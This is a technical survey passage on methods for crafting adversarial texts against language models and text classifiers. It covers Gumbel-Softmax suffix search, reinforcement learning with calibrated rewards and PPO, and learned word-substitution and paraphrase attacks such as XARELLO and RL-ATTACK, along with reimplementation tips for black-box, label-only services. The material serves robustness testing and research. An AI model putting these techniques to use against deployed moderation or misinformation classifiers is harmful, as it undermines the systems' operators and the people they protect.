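The search starts with a table of scores W, laid out like the probability table described earlier, with a row for each position k and a column for each token v. Softmax could turn each row into probabilities for drawing a token, but the draw would block the gradient because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the token, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

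Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed a way round this. Their starting point is a known trick for drawing a token. For each token, take a random number r between 0 and 1, compute the noise g = −ln(−ln r), and add it to the token's score. The token with the highest total wins, and each one wins exactly as often as its softmax probability requires. Jang and colleagues then replaced "take the highest" with a second softmax, which has a smooth slope everywhere. In the version that Soor and colleagues use, the weight of token v at position k is

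Pₖᵥ = exp((W̃ₖᵥ + gₖᵥ)/τ) / Σᵤ exp((W̃ₖᵤ + gₖᵤ)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens u, τ is the temperature, and W̃ is the score table after masking. The target model receives the weighted average of all token embeddings, Σᵥ Pₖᵥ Eᵥ, in place of a single token's embedding. Every step is now smooth, so a backward pass can show how to adjust each score in the table.

The mask on label words works within this formula by giving each blocked token a score of minus infinity. The token's weight in the mixture is then exactly zero, whatever the noise and temperature. Soor and colleagues also block non-English characters and control symbols.

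The temperature controls how close the mixture comes to a single word. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the noise is added, the first has a weight of 0.67 at τ = 1 and more than 0.9999 at τ = 0.1. At low temperatures the model's input is close to real text, but Jang and colleagues warn that the gradients then vary widely from one draw to the next. They recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it to a small one. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes a variant called straight-through, which gives the model the single winning token and uses the mixture only to compute the gradient. Song and colleagues used a similar method to pass gradients through their decoder.

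Soor and colleagues lower the temperature only from 1.0 to 0.9, which raises the first token's weight in the example above from 0.67 to 0.70. They also add a reward for spreading weight over many tokens, to keep the search from settling too early. The model's input may therefore be a mixture of tokens for much of the training, while the finished attack text uses only the highest-scoring token in each row. Those tokens may not fool the model even if the mixture did. When Soor and colleagues tested the finished texts, the four-token text lowered accuracy on all five tasks for the model it was trained on. Anyone using the method can guard against a gap between the mixture and the finished text by extracting the text at regular intervals during training, testing it on real inputs, and keeping the best version.

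Soor and colleagues aim to maximise the cross-entropy of the correct label, corrected for the model's existing bias. However, their full training loss, as printed, adds this term to penalties that the tester should minimise. Minimising the whole sum would push the model towards the correct answer, so the term needs a minus sign in any reimplementation.

The mixtures, like Gao and Oates's vector, work only on a model that accepts embeddings as input, so the tester has to run the search on their own machine.

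## Learning one attack text by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for each attack text, not access to the target's embeddings or gradients. Its updates still use gradients, but only those of the tester's own generator.

### The policy gradient

Let π(t) be the probability that the generator draws attack text t, let θ stand for the generator's adjustable numbers, and let R(t) be the reward. The tester wants to maximise the expected reward

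J = Σ π(t) R(t), summed over all possible texts t.

A small change in θ changes the probabilities but not the rewards, because the target model doesn't depend on θ. The gradient of J with respect to θ is therefore

∇J = Σ R(t) ∇π(t).

Nobody can compute this sum over some 10¹⁷ texts. Nor can the tester estimate it by averaging over drawn texts, because the terms aren't weighted by π(t). The log-derivative trick supplies the missing weight. The slope of log π is the slope of π divided by π, so ∇π(t) = π(t) ∇log π(t), and

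∇J = Σ π(t) R(t) ∇log π(t) = E[ R(t) ∇log π(t) ].

This is an average over texts that the generator draws, so the tester can estimate it from a sample of them. For each text, the tester queries the target, computes the reward and multiplies it by ∇log π(t), which the generator's software supplies. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists several names for the method, including REINFORCE and the score function estimator. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a count of changed answers as well as a probability.

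### One update with two words

Suppose the generator must choose a one-word attack text, either "river" or "copper". Both words have a score of 0, so softmax gives each a probability of 0.5. The reward is 1.0 for "river" and 0.2 for "copper".

With softmax, the entry of ∇log π for the drawn word is 1 minus its probability, and the entry for any other word is the negative of that word's probability. Drawing "river" gives (0.5, −0.5) for the scores of "river" and "copper", and drawing "copper" gives (−0.5, 0.5). The next table shows these values multiplied by the reward and, separately, by the reward minus 0.6.

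| Word drawn | Reward | Change in the two scores | Change after subtracting 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 1.0 | (+0.5, −0.5) | (+0.2, −0.2) |
| copper | 0.2 | (−0.1, +0.1) | (+0.2, −0.2) |

Without the subtraction, the average change is the true gradient, (+0.2, −0.2). But drawing "copper" raises its score, even though it is the worse word, because its reward is positive. With a step size of 10, one such draw would raise its probability to 88%.

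The baseline here is the average reward, 0.6. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, which is 0.4 for "river" and −0.4 for "copper". Both draws now change the scores in the same way, so a single query gives the exact gradient. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.2 and −0.2, the probability of "river" rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.68.

Subtracting a baseline b doesn't shift the average, because

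E[ b ∇log π(t) ] = b Σ ∇π(t) = b ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* points out that the baseline b must not depend on the candidate the generator has just drawn, because then b could not be factored out of the sum.

The best constant baseline for a given policy is

b* = E[ R ‖∇log π‖² ] / E[ ‖∇log π‖² ],

a formula that *Collective is different* (2025) derives for a study of self-organised patterns. It gives 0.6 in the example, since both draws have gradients of equal length. Later in training it can differ a lot from the average reward. Once "river" has a probability of 0.9, the average reward is 0.92 but the best baseline is 0.28. At that point the average is actually worse than no baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.19 in each score's change, against 0.08. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score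 Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, show that such gaps can be arbitrarily large, but find that an expected-reward baseline usually does about as well as the optimal one.

When the attack text is a single word chosen from two, a baseline can remove all the noise in the update. In a longer text, much of the noise remains because the whole text receives one reward. If a four-word text receives a reward of 0.8 and only the third word had any effect, the update still credits all four. Averaging over more draws eventually distinguishes the word that mattered from the others, and the variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of draws, but every draw requires queries to the model.

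### The calibrated reward

Soor, Ghosh and Sur's Gumbel-Softmax search needs the target's gradients. Their *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025) removes that requirement. It uses the probability table described earlier to generate attack texts of 4, 6 or 10 tokens. They trained these texts on three small language models and lowered accuracy on most of the five tasks.

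Their reward starts from the cross-entropy of the correct label y when the model receives the wrapped input w(x), the attack text t and the answer prompt p, "The answer is:". From this they subtract the cross-entropy of the same label after p alone:

CalCE = −log P(y | w(x), t, p) + log P(y | p).

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.05 after the bare answer prompt and 0.80 after the full question. The calibrated cross-entropy is ln(0.05/0.80) = −2.77. An attack text that lowers the second probability to 0.20 raises the cross-entropy to −1.39, so higher values mean a stronger attack. In one place the paper describes lower values as weaker confidence in the correct label. This contradicts the formula, so it is safer to interpret the published numbers by the formula.

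The subtraction is meant to correct for label bias, but P(y | p) doesn't depend on the attack text, so it is constant for a given label. In the example, the attack raises the score by 1.39 with or without the subtraction. If each label had a single spelling, the subtraction could not change which attack text scores best on a given set of inputs.

The idea comes from *Calibrate Before Use* by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), but they measured the bias differently. They kept the whole prompt, including its worked examples, and replaced only the test input with a string such as "N/A". They stress that the bias depends on the rest of the prompt. By that logic, the null prompt for an attack should contain the attack text. The test would then show whether that text pushes the model towards "no" even when there is no question to answer.

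More recent evidence also suggests that the bias measured with one prompt is a poor predictor of the bias with another. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, estimated label corrections for 12 open models and transferred them between prompts, models and datasets. A correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 10% of transfers between prompts, 10% between models and 22% between datasets.

*Batch Calibration* (2023) found that when both slots of a natural language inference template were filled with "N/A", the model leaned towards "entailment", perhaps because the two texts match. Bhatt and Ivanova avoid artificial inputs by averaging each label's log-probability over about 100 real questions, with each label correct equally often. A tester can compute these averages with and without the attack text. The difference shows how much of the attack's effect is a general push towards one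 label.

Another weakness of the reward is that it never compares the correct label with the wrong one. TinyLlama, one of the target models, classified film reviews with 50% accuracy before any attack, which is no better than guessing. Yet its average calibrated cross-entropy was −5.18, meaning the correct label was roughly 180 times as probable after the review and instruction as after the bare answer prompt. Most of that increase probably comes from the format of the question. Almost any word can follow "The answer is:" alone, but a review and an instruction make a sentiment word likely, whether or not it is the correct one.

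An attack text can therefore earn a reward by making every label less likely. If "yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.06 and "no" from 0.30 to 0.03, the cross-entropy of "yes" rises by 2.3, but the answer is still "yes". Something like this may have happened on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A ten-token text trained against Qwen2-1.5B raised that model's calibrated cross-entropy by 0.81 and left its accuracy unchanged. The paper interprets a similar pattern on yes/no questions as a shift of the decision boundary that changes few answers. Rescaling the label probabilities to add up to 1 before computing the reward would remove the incentive. In the example, "yes" would then have a probability of 0.67 before and after the attack.

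### Combining the spellings

A label can have many spellings, and Soor and colleagues compute the calibrated cross-entropy for each. They combine the results with

R = −log Σ exp(−CalCE(s)), summed over the spellings s of the correct label.

This works as a soft minimum, so the lowest value largely determines the result. If an attack text brings "yes" to 3.0 but leaves "Yes" at 0.5, the reward is 0.42. If it brings both to 3.0, the reward is 2.31. The generator therefore gains little by merely switching the model from one spelling to another.

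Here the null score does matter, because the sum inside the logarithm is Σ P(s | w(x), t, p) / P(s | p), which gives more weight to a spelling that rarely follows the bare answer prompt. A change of 0.01 in the probability of a rare synonym can affect the sum more than a change of 0.10 in "yes". Soor and colleagues include words such as "right" and "correct" among their label forms, so the choice of list affects the reward. A tester should fix the list before the search and include tokens that begin with a space, as Bhatt and Ivanova do, because many models treat "Yes" with and without a leading space as different tokens.

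### Penalties and the size of each update

The full reward subtracts two penalties:

R̂ = R − λ CE(t) − β KL(π ‖ U).

The first is the fluency penalty mentioned earlier, where CE(t) is the cross-entropy of the attack text under the target model. The last term measures how far the table has moved from U, the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. For K positions and a vocabulary of V tokens, it works out as

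KL(π ‖ U) = K log V − H(π),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the generator spreads its probability. Since K log V never changes, penalising distance from uniform is the same as rewarding entropy. The method also contains an explicit entropy bonus with a weight of 0.001, so the two terms do the same job, and anyone tuning one of them has to take the other into account.

The penalty KL(π ‖ U) has the same value for every candidate drawn from the same table. If a program computes it once and adds it to the rewards as a constant, it acts like a baseline and has no effect on the average update. For the penalty to work inside the reward, the program has to give each candidate its own value, log π(t) − log U(t). The separate entropy bonus avoids this problem because the program differentiates it directly.

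Soor and colleagues use a moving average of past rewards for each task as the baseline. This corrects for differences between tasks but not between inputs, so a candidate tried on an easy review still looks better than an equally good one tried on a hard review. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which trains prompts that help a model, addresses this by trying several prompts on the same input, subtracting that input's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, training to rewrite sentences in another style often collapsed until the researchers rescaled the rewards by hand.

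The updates follow proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO lets the tester take several update steps with one batch of rewards, which saves queries. After the first step, however, the candidates come from an outdated table. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

r = π_new(t) / π_old(t),

and multiplies it by the advantage A. To stop the table from moving too far on old evidence, it maximises

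E[ min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ],

where "clip" replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a good candidate stops gaining once its probability has risen by 20%. For a ten-token text, this happens when each token's probability has risen by just under 2%, since the ratio multiplies over positions.

In the original experiments on simulated robots, PPO scored 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the ratio, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Soor and colleagues' formula has the ratio but no clipping, and only an optional penalty for moving away from the old table. With one step per batch, the ratio is 1 when the program computes the gradient, and the method reduces to the plain policy gradient with a baseline. A reimplementation that reuses batches should add clipping.

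### How far 200 iterations can go

Training ran for 200 iterations with 32 task examples each, or 6,400 examples in total. Even with a new attack text for every example, the generator could try at most 6,400 texts. If it kept sampling uniformly from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, about four out of five tokens would never appear at a given position.

The step size was 0.05. In plain gradient descent, averaged over the batch, a token drawn once with an advantage of 1 therefore gains about 0.05/32 = 0.0016 in score. It needs to gain about 10.3 to become as probable as the other 29,999 tokens together, so the update rule as printed would leave the table almost uniform after 200 iterations. An optimiser that rescales each step, such as Adam, moves the table much faster, but it can also give a large boost to tokens that happened to come up early. A useful check is to compare the trained text with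 the best of 6,400 random texts scored in the same way. If the two do equally well on held-out inputs, the policy has learned nothing useful.

A shorter list of words makes the search much easier. Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, used the same kind of table to find prompts that improve a model's answers. Training was unstable and even diverged with large vocabularies, so they limited the list to 50 to 200 entries, taken from frequent phrases in the training texts. They allowed 8,000 calls in their main experiments on RoBERTa, and training with GPT-3 converged within 12,000. For an attack, using only harmless words, which keeps the correct answer the same, also reduces the vocabulary to this size.

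Diao and colleagues found the plain policy gradient too noisy to converge reliably, so they subtracted the current batch's average loss from each candidate's loss to get its advantage. That average includes the candidate's own loss, which makes every advantage slightly too small. Dividing the sum of the gradient terms by one less than the number of candidates corrects this exactly.

### Why independent positions are a limitation

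The table draws each position's token independently, so the probability of an attack text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose "river copper" and "seldom therefore" both get a reward of 1, while the mixed pairs "river therefore" and "seldom copper" get 0. A table that gives each word a probability of 0.5 will draw a mixed pair half of the time. No table can give each good pair a probability of 0.5 and the mixed pairs zero.

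The average gradient doesn't help at this point either. "River" gets a reward of 1 with "copper" and 0 with "therefore", for an average of 0.5, and "seldom" has the same average, so only chance can break the tie. Once the probability of "river" reaches 0.6, "copper" has a higher average reward than "therefore", and the table moves towards "river copper". So the table can represent a combination only by concentrating probability on it and giving up the alternatives.

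Real attack texts seem to depend on combinations of words. When Liu and colleagues altered the words or the order of their attack texts, every altered version flipped at most 4% of held-out documents, compared with 43% for the originals. A word that works only in one combination receives little reward while the other positions are still random, so training the table tends to favour words that help a little whatever the other words are.

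A generator can avoid this by choosing each token based on the earlier ones. For example, it can make "copper" more likely after "river" and "therefore" more likely after "seldom". Deng and colleagues built one by adding a small trainable layer to a frozen language model with 82 million parameters. *StablePrompt* (2024) trains a language model with PPO to write the whole prompt one token at a time.

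It is not clear how much this helps in practice. On RoBERTa, the independent table of Diao and colleagues averaged 45.8 over eleven tasks, while the method of Deng and colleagues averaged 43.3. Both groups were trying to improve the model rather than attack it, and the limit of 8,000 calls may have favoured the simpler generator. In their own sentiment experiments, Deng and colleagues trained five-token prompts for 12,000 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 32 examples per prompt. This takes about 6 million model runs, which is practical on one's own computer but too expensive on most paid services. A tester also needs only one good text, so a table that settles on a single combination is acceptable if that combination is strong. The tester can check this by repeating the training from different random starts and comparing the results.

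### If the service returns only labels

Soor and colleagues use a reward that depends on the target model's probabilities for both the labels and the attack text, so several parts need replacing when the model returns only labels.

| Part of the method | What it needs from the target | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the correct label | Label probabilities | Share of inputs whose answer becomes wrong |
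| Null score | Label probabilities without an input | Equal numbers of each correct label in every batch |
| Soft minimum over spellings | Probability of each spelling | A program that reads all spellings as the same answer |
| Fluency penalty | Probability of the attack text | A separate language model, such as GPT-2 |
| Entropy bonus and PPO | Nothing | None needed |

Losing the null score matters little, because it hardly affects the ranking of attack texts. *LAMPO* (2024) notes that this kind of calibration is unavailable for many black-box models anyway. Balanced batches stop the generator from earning a high reward just by pushing the model away from the most common label, although they don't measure the model's bias.

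Replacing the main reward causes more trouble. A candidate that flips no answers gets a reward of 0, and if every candidate in a batch scores 0, there is no advantage to learn from. If one random text in 1,000 flips any answers, the generator learns nothing from 97% of batches of 32 candidates. To reduce this problem, the tester can start from a text that already flips a few answers, or include inputs on which the model is easily swayed, which they can find by checking which answers change after small harmless edits. These inputs make the attack look stronger than it is, so they belong in the search but not in the final measurement.

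If a service returns only the probabilities of the allowed answers, as Jev does, the tester can keep the main reward and replace only the fluency penalty. Deng and colleagues used a separate model to enforce fluency in another way. At each step, they restricted the generator to the 20 tokens to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability of coming next. The perplexity of their prompts (the exponential of the cross-entropy per token) fell from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the content of the rewritten sentence also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4. The independent table can't use this restriction directly, because the permitted tokens depend on the ones before them.

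### Natural attack texts in the black-box setting

*NUAT-GAN* (2024) trains a generator to produce natural attack texts without access to the target's gradients. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to produce samples that fool a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. This makes the generator's output more realistic. Song and colleagues also used a GAN for their natural phrases, but they steered it with the target's gradients.

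That method can't be used with a black-box target. Instead, the generator writes a phrase, the tester adds it to a batch of inputs, and the target returns labels or probabilities. The tester can use these outputs directly to compute a reward for the phrase, or indirectly to train a substitute model that imitates the target and guides the generator. The direct version uses the policy gradient from above, which raises the log-probability of phrases with a positive advantage and lowers that of those with a negative one, without differentiating through the target.

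The discriminator belongs to the tester, so its verdict can enter the same reward without any extra queries:

R(t) = share of answers flipped + λ D(t),

where D(t) is the discriminator's probability that the phrase is real text. Suppose one phrase flips 6 of 10 answers but has D = 0.1, and another flips 4 and has D = 0.8. With λ = 0.5, they earn 0.65 and 0.80, so the more natural phrase wins. With λ = 0.2, the stronger attack wins, by 0.62 to 0.56. The choice of λ therefore determines what "best attack" means, and a report on such a test should state it. A high D(t) also doesn't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same.

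### How training fails

In early collapse, the generator settles on one text before it has tried many others. The entropy of each position drops to nearly zero within the first few iterations, and batches fill with identical candidates. The average reward then stays flat. Identical candidates earn the same reward apart from noise, so their advantages are close to zero and give the generator almost no signal to change. Runs with other random starts end on different texts, some of them much better. A smaller step size or a larger entropy bonus usually delays the collapse. If the bonus is too large, the entropy never falls and the final text is little better than a random draw.

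A noisy reward hides real progress or creates the appearance of it. The noise can come from the inputs in the batch or from a model that answers the same request differently each time. *GRL-Prompt* (2024), which trains prompts for commercial models, reports that varying responses slow reinforcement learning and make it harder to converge. To check for noise, the tester can score one fixed text 20 times on fresh batches. If these scores vary as much as the scores of different candidates, the generator is learning mostly from chance. Another sign is that the best text of the run scores far lower when the tester scores it again.

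More inputs per candidate reduce the noise, but giving every candidate in a batch the same inputs often takes fewer queries. If one candidate gets easy reviews and another gets hard ones, the difference between their rewards partly reflects the reviews. Using the same reviews for both cancels out most of this effect. Deng and colleagues also repeated the reward measurement four times for each prompt in their style task. A tester should store the best candidates during training and choose the final text by measuring them again on the separate selection set. Taking the most probable token at each position instead may produce a text that the generator never tried.

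The generator can also raise its reward by putting the answer in the attack text. Zhao and colleagues showed that language models tend to repeat answers that appear near the end of a prompt. When GPT-3's prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative one as examples, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. An attack text directly before "The answer is:" is well placed to exploit this tendency. The reward rises quickly, and the finished text contains "no", "false" or a synonym. Soor and colleagues blocked label words in their gradient-based search, but their reinforcement learning paper doesn't describe doing so.

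Eight of the nine attack texts that Liu and colleagues found for their main datasets contain "no" or "false", but these label words may not be solely responsible for the effect, because the texts stopped working when other words changed. To check what the label word contributes, the tester can replace it with its opposite, delete it, and try it alone in the same position. If "no" by itself flips most of the answers, the attack exploits the model's known tendency to repeat recent words. If replacing "no" with "yes" makes the model answer "yes" instead, the rest of the text may be making the model copy whichever answer the text contains. The tester can also rename the answer options to A and B, after which a text that relies on the model copying "no" should lose much of its effect.

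## Training a generator to rewrite each input

A rewriting policy is universal in a different sense from a fixed attack text, because the tester reuses the rule for choosing edits rather than the edits themselves. The same policy might replace an adjective in one film review and misspell a verb in another.

Attacks such as TextFooler also edit each input differently, but they start afresh each time, so nothing learned about the target from one input helps with the next. Training a policy carries that information over to new inputs. To measure how much this helps, the tester can run the same attack on held-out inputs twice, once with the trained policy and once with the policy from before training. The difference between the two results is the universal part of the attack, because only the trained policy has learned from the target's outputs on other inputs. The rest comes from the generator's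 earlier training on ordinary text and from searching each input separately.

Most rewriting policies still have to query the target on each new input to see which edits work, so using them takes more queries than using a fixed text.

### One sentence, step by step

Replacing words one at a time is a series of decisions, which suits reinforcement learning. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, define the parts as follows for XARELLO, their attack on classifiers that detect misinformation:

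- The state is the current text, together with the label the target gave the original.
- An action is a pair (j, k), which means replacing the token at position j with candidate k from a list of possible replacements.
- The reward is 1 if the target's answer changes. Otherwise it is the change in the target's probability, with a plus sign if the target has moved closer to a different answer.

An episode is a series of actions on one text. It ends when the answer changes or the attacker reaches the maximum number of edits. One of their examples is the sentence "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!", which a classifier correctly labels as not credible. The probabilities below are invented.

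| Edit | Text | Probability of "not credible" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Drinking orange juice causes DEATH! | 0.95 | |
| 1 | Drinking orange juice provokes DEATH! | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Consuming orange juice provokes DEATH! | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 3 | Consuming orange juice brings DEATH! | 0.40 | 1 |

A greedy search would have undone the second edit because it made the classifier more confident. But the third edit may have worked only because of the second. XARELLO can take this into account because it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and choosing the best available action from then on. After each edit, training moves the estimate towards

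r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the edit, s′ is the new text, the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, the third edit is worth 1. If no other continuation is better, the second is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.85 and the first 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.915. The second edit thus ends up with a high value despite its negative reward. This method is Q-learning. Other rewriting attacks use the policy gradient instead, as in the search for a single attack text.

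### The first learned rewriters

Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, trained a network to rewrite text. The network handles both words and characters, so it can paraphrase and misspell, for example turning "movie was good" into "film is gud". They first trained it to do this on about 5 million pairs of texts, without any target model. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to make changes that fool a particular classifier.

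Their reward is a weighted sum of the target's probability of error (weight 1), similarity of meaning (0.5) and similarity of spelling (0.25). The baseline is the reward of the greedy text, which the network writes by picking the most probable option at every step, so a sampled text has a positive advantage only if it earns a higher reward than the greedy text. The printed loss multiplies this advantage by the log-probability of the greedy text. A reimplementation should use the log-probability of the sampled text instead, because the printed version reinforces the greedy text when the sampled text did better.

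The attack cut the accuracy of a film review classifier from 90% to 18.5%, and that of a news classifier from 89% to about 25%. Before reinforcement learning, the same network cut their accuracy only to about 56% and 59%, so reinforcement learning against the target accounts for roughly half of the drop. The details of the architecture mattered much less. When Vijayaraghavan and Roy removed either of two special components, accuracy under attack was only 3 to 7 points higher.

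They also asked people to label the sentiment of 100 texts that had changed the classifier's answer, and 94.6% of these labels matched the original ones. This is good evidence that most of the changed answers were errors.

*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021) trains a policy that edits a whole collection of texts at once. The state is a list of frequent words whose deletion changes the target's predictions. An action selects a word from the list, one of 14 kinds of change and a replacement. The program then makes this change in every text that contains the word and hasn't yet fooled the target. The changes range from substituting a synonym to replacing a letter with a similar-looking digit. The policy can't change some words, such as web addresses in spam, because a broken link would defeat the purpose of the email.

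The reward rises as the target classifier's probability for the correct label falls. If a text fools the target, the reward also depends on the text's similarity to the original, spelling, grammar and share of words changed. After training with PPO, the policy fooled classifiers on 31.8% of held-out emails, 12.7% of tweets, 46.2% of restaurant and business reviews and 30.2% of online comments. The rates on the training texts were similar (33.2%, 15.0%, 39.4% and 31.2%), so the policy had hardly overfitted.

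Sabir and colleagues didn't test an untrained version, so we don't know how much the policy contributed beyond the word list. The list itself contains information about the target. In emails, for instance, changing "click", "attached" or "thanks" affected many predictions. The policy also can't change a new text that contains none of the listed words.

Maimon and Rokach named this kind of attack in *A universal adversarial policy for text classifiers*. Their policy replaces words with synonyms, and its targets included BERT classifiers for film reviews, toxic comments, medical texts and natural language inference. It succeeded after training on only 500 texts, which suggests that the targets make similar mistakes across many texts.

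Training on 500 texts still takes at least 25,000 queries, because Maimon and Rokach's published code runs 25,000 episodes on them, an average of 50 per text, and each episode needs at least one query. With 50,000 training texts, the code runs 50,000 episodes. Its settings match deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q. They include a memory of 10,000 to 25,000 past steps, from which the network can learn repeatedly without querying the target again. The texts supplied with the code are filtered by length and may cover only some of the classes, so success rates on them may not hold for the full datasets.

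### XARELLO and the length of the text

Przybyła and colleagues tested XARELLO with and without training. For each position in the text, BERT suggests 20 replacements. A second copy of BERT turns the text into vectors. Two small layers then estimate Q from the vector for a position and a vector for the proposed replacement. These layers have 8,570 parameters, but training also adjusts the 110 million parameters in the second copy of BERT.

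During training, the program goes through the texts 20 times. Each time, it runs five episodes per text, with up to five edits in each episode. It sometimes takes a random action to explore. At attack time, the network stays fixed and the program always takes the action with the highest estimated Q, after lowering the scores of actions it has already tried. It starts with ten episodes of up to five edits and moves to longer ones, ending with a single episode of up to 50. For long texts, the limits are five times higher.

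The table gives the results against a BERT classifier. Success here means any changed answer, including on texts that the classifier originally got wrong.

| Task | Success, untrained | Success, trained | Queries, untrained | Queries, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 86.2% | 99.5% | 74 | 7 |
| Propaganda in sentences | 76.9% | 96.2% | 90 | 30 |
| Rumours in discussion threads | 33.3% | 43.6% | 764 | 632 |
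| Bias in news articles | 56.0% | 58.3% | 600 | 564 |

Training helped far more with short texts than with long ones. A news article can fill the 512-token limit, which gives 512 × 20 = 10,240 possible first edits. Five edits are rarely enough to change the classifier's answer on such a text, so the network had few successes to learn from during training. Przybyła and colleagues suggest including longer episodes in training. The target also matters, though, since training raised the success rate on rumour threads from 53.7% to 97.3% against a weaker LSTM classifier.

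The seven queries per text in fact checking don't include training. The program went through 3,200 texts 20 times, using 5 to 25 queries per text each time, for a total of 320,000 to 1.6 million queries. Training saved about 67 queries per attacked text, so it reduces the total number of queries only after roughly 5,000 to 24,000 texts. Training may suit someone who attacks the same moderation system for months, or a company that can query its own model cheaply. A tester with a few hundred texts and a paid service would do better with the untrained attack.

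Przybyła and colleagues also read 67 texts in which XARELLO had made the classifier miss propaganda. Many edits replaced part of a word and produced a non-word, such as "vassations" for "vocations". Others swapped an emotive word for a bland one, such as "own" for "aggressive", and about half of these swaps were ungrammatical. Loaded language is a common propaganda technique, so the classifier's new label may be correct once the loaded word is gone.

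### Paraphrasing whole sentences

XARELLO can't add, delete or reorder words. In *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2022) instead used the policy gradient to train a paraphrase model that rewrites whole sentences. They built it on T5, a network that turns one text into another. In every training condition, the trained model fooled sentiment classifiers more often than the untrained one.

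In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) reward the model according to how much its paraphrase lowers the correct label's probability, up to a maximum, but give no reward if the paraphrase breaks any constraint. For example, the paraphrase must have a similarity of at least 0.8 to the original, and a natural language inference model must put the probability of a contradiction below 20%. A penalty also keeps the trained model close to the original paraphraser.

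Two constraints came from trial and error. One limits the difference in length between the two sentences to 30 characters, because the generator could otherwise produce very short sentences. The other forbids adding phrases such as "however" at the start or end, because these can soften a sentence without really rewriting it. Even so, one successful paraphrase broke off mid-number, changing "EUR 59.9 million" to "EUR 59".

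An attack by Roth and colleagues succeeds if at least one of 48 paraphrases succeeds. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of success, 91% of attacks would succeed. Reports of such success rates should therefore include the number of attempts.

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a similar paraphraser with PPO but used a weighted sum as the reward:

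0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × MI.

Here p is the target's probability for the correct label. MI (mutual implication) is the average of an inference model's probabilities that the original entails the paraphrase and that the paraphrase entails the original. Because the reward is a sum, a strong attack can offset a loss of meaning. A paraphrase with p = 0.60 and MI = 0.90 gets a reward of 0.65, while one with p = 0.05 and MI = 0.40 gets 0.675, although its meaning has probably changed. A hard constraint on meaning would give the second paraphrase no reward. Kassem and Saad found that a policy trained against one classifier also worked against others for the same dataset. Their main aim was to produce examples for retraining the classifier.

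### RL-ATTACK

Later work applies learned word substitution to other targets, including systems that retrieve documents before answering (*The Silent Saboteur*, 2025). *RL-ATTACK* applies it to natural language inference and includes an untrained control. Its generator is BERT, which was trained on ordinary text to predict a hidden word from the words around it. Training the generator changes only about 0.6 million of BERT's 109.5 million parameters. Most of these are the 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights of a single layer, and another 30,522 each raise or lower one token's score regardless of context. Training can therefore make the generator favour tokens that often cause the target to make errors, but it leaves BERT's encoding of the sentence unchanged.

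In each training step, the program picks random positions in a text, draws replacements from the generator's probabilities and sends the result to the target model. The default reward is the drop in the correct label's probability. *RL-ATTACK* also tests two other versions. One multiplies the drop by the target's original confidence, so the same drop earns a larger reward when the target was more confident. For example, if the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.35, the reward is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

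The other passes the drop in confidence through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A drop of 0.60 gives a reward of 0.65, no change gives 0.50, and a rise of 0.60 gives 0.35. The paper describes increases in confidence as penalised, but their reward is still positive and the update formula subtracts no baseline, so an edit that raises confidence still becomes more likely whenever the program samples it.

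At attack time, the program edits only the hypothesis, in three steps:

1. It removes each token of the hypothesis in turn and selects the three whose removal lowers the probability of the correct label most.
2. At each selected position, it tries up to 40 replacements that the generator rates most probable, and keeps those that lower the probability most.
3. It stops when the target's answer changes or the queries run out.

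In one successful attack, replacing only the full stop after "people" with the letter g changed the target's prediction from entailment, with 92% confidence, to neutral, with 58%.

The untrained control uses the same search but with the original BERT as the generator. The table gives results on SNLI and on MNLI, a second inference dataset. The matched part of MNLI comes from the same kinds of text as its training data, and the mismatched part comes from other kinds.

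| Dataset | Generator | Accuracy after attack | Queries | Similarity | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Untrained | 5.73% | 18 | 0.60 | 6.0% |
| SNLI | Trained | 2.03% | 13 | 0.65 | 5.1% |
| MNLI matched | Untrained | 3.00% | 14 | 0.58 | 4.5% |
| MNLI matched | Trained | 0.90% | 15 | 0.70 | 3.2% |
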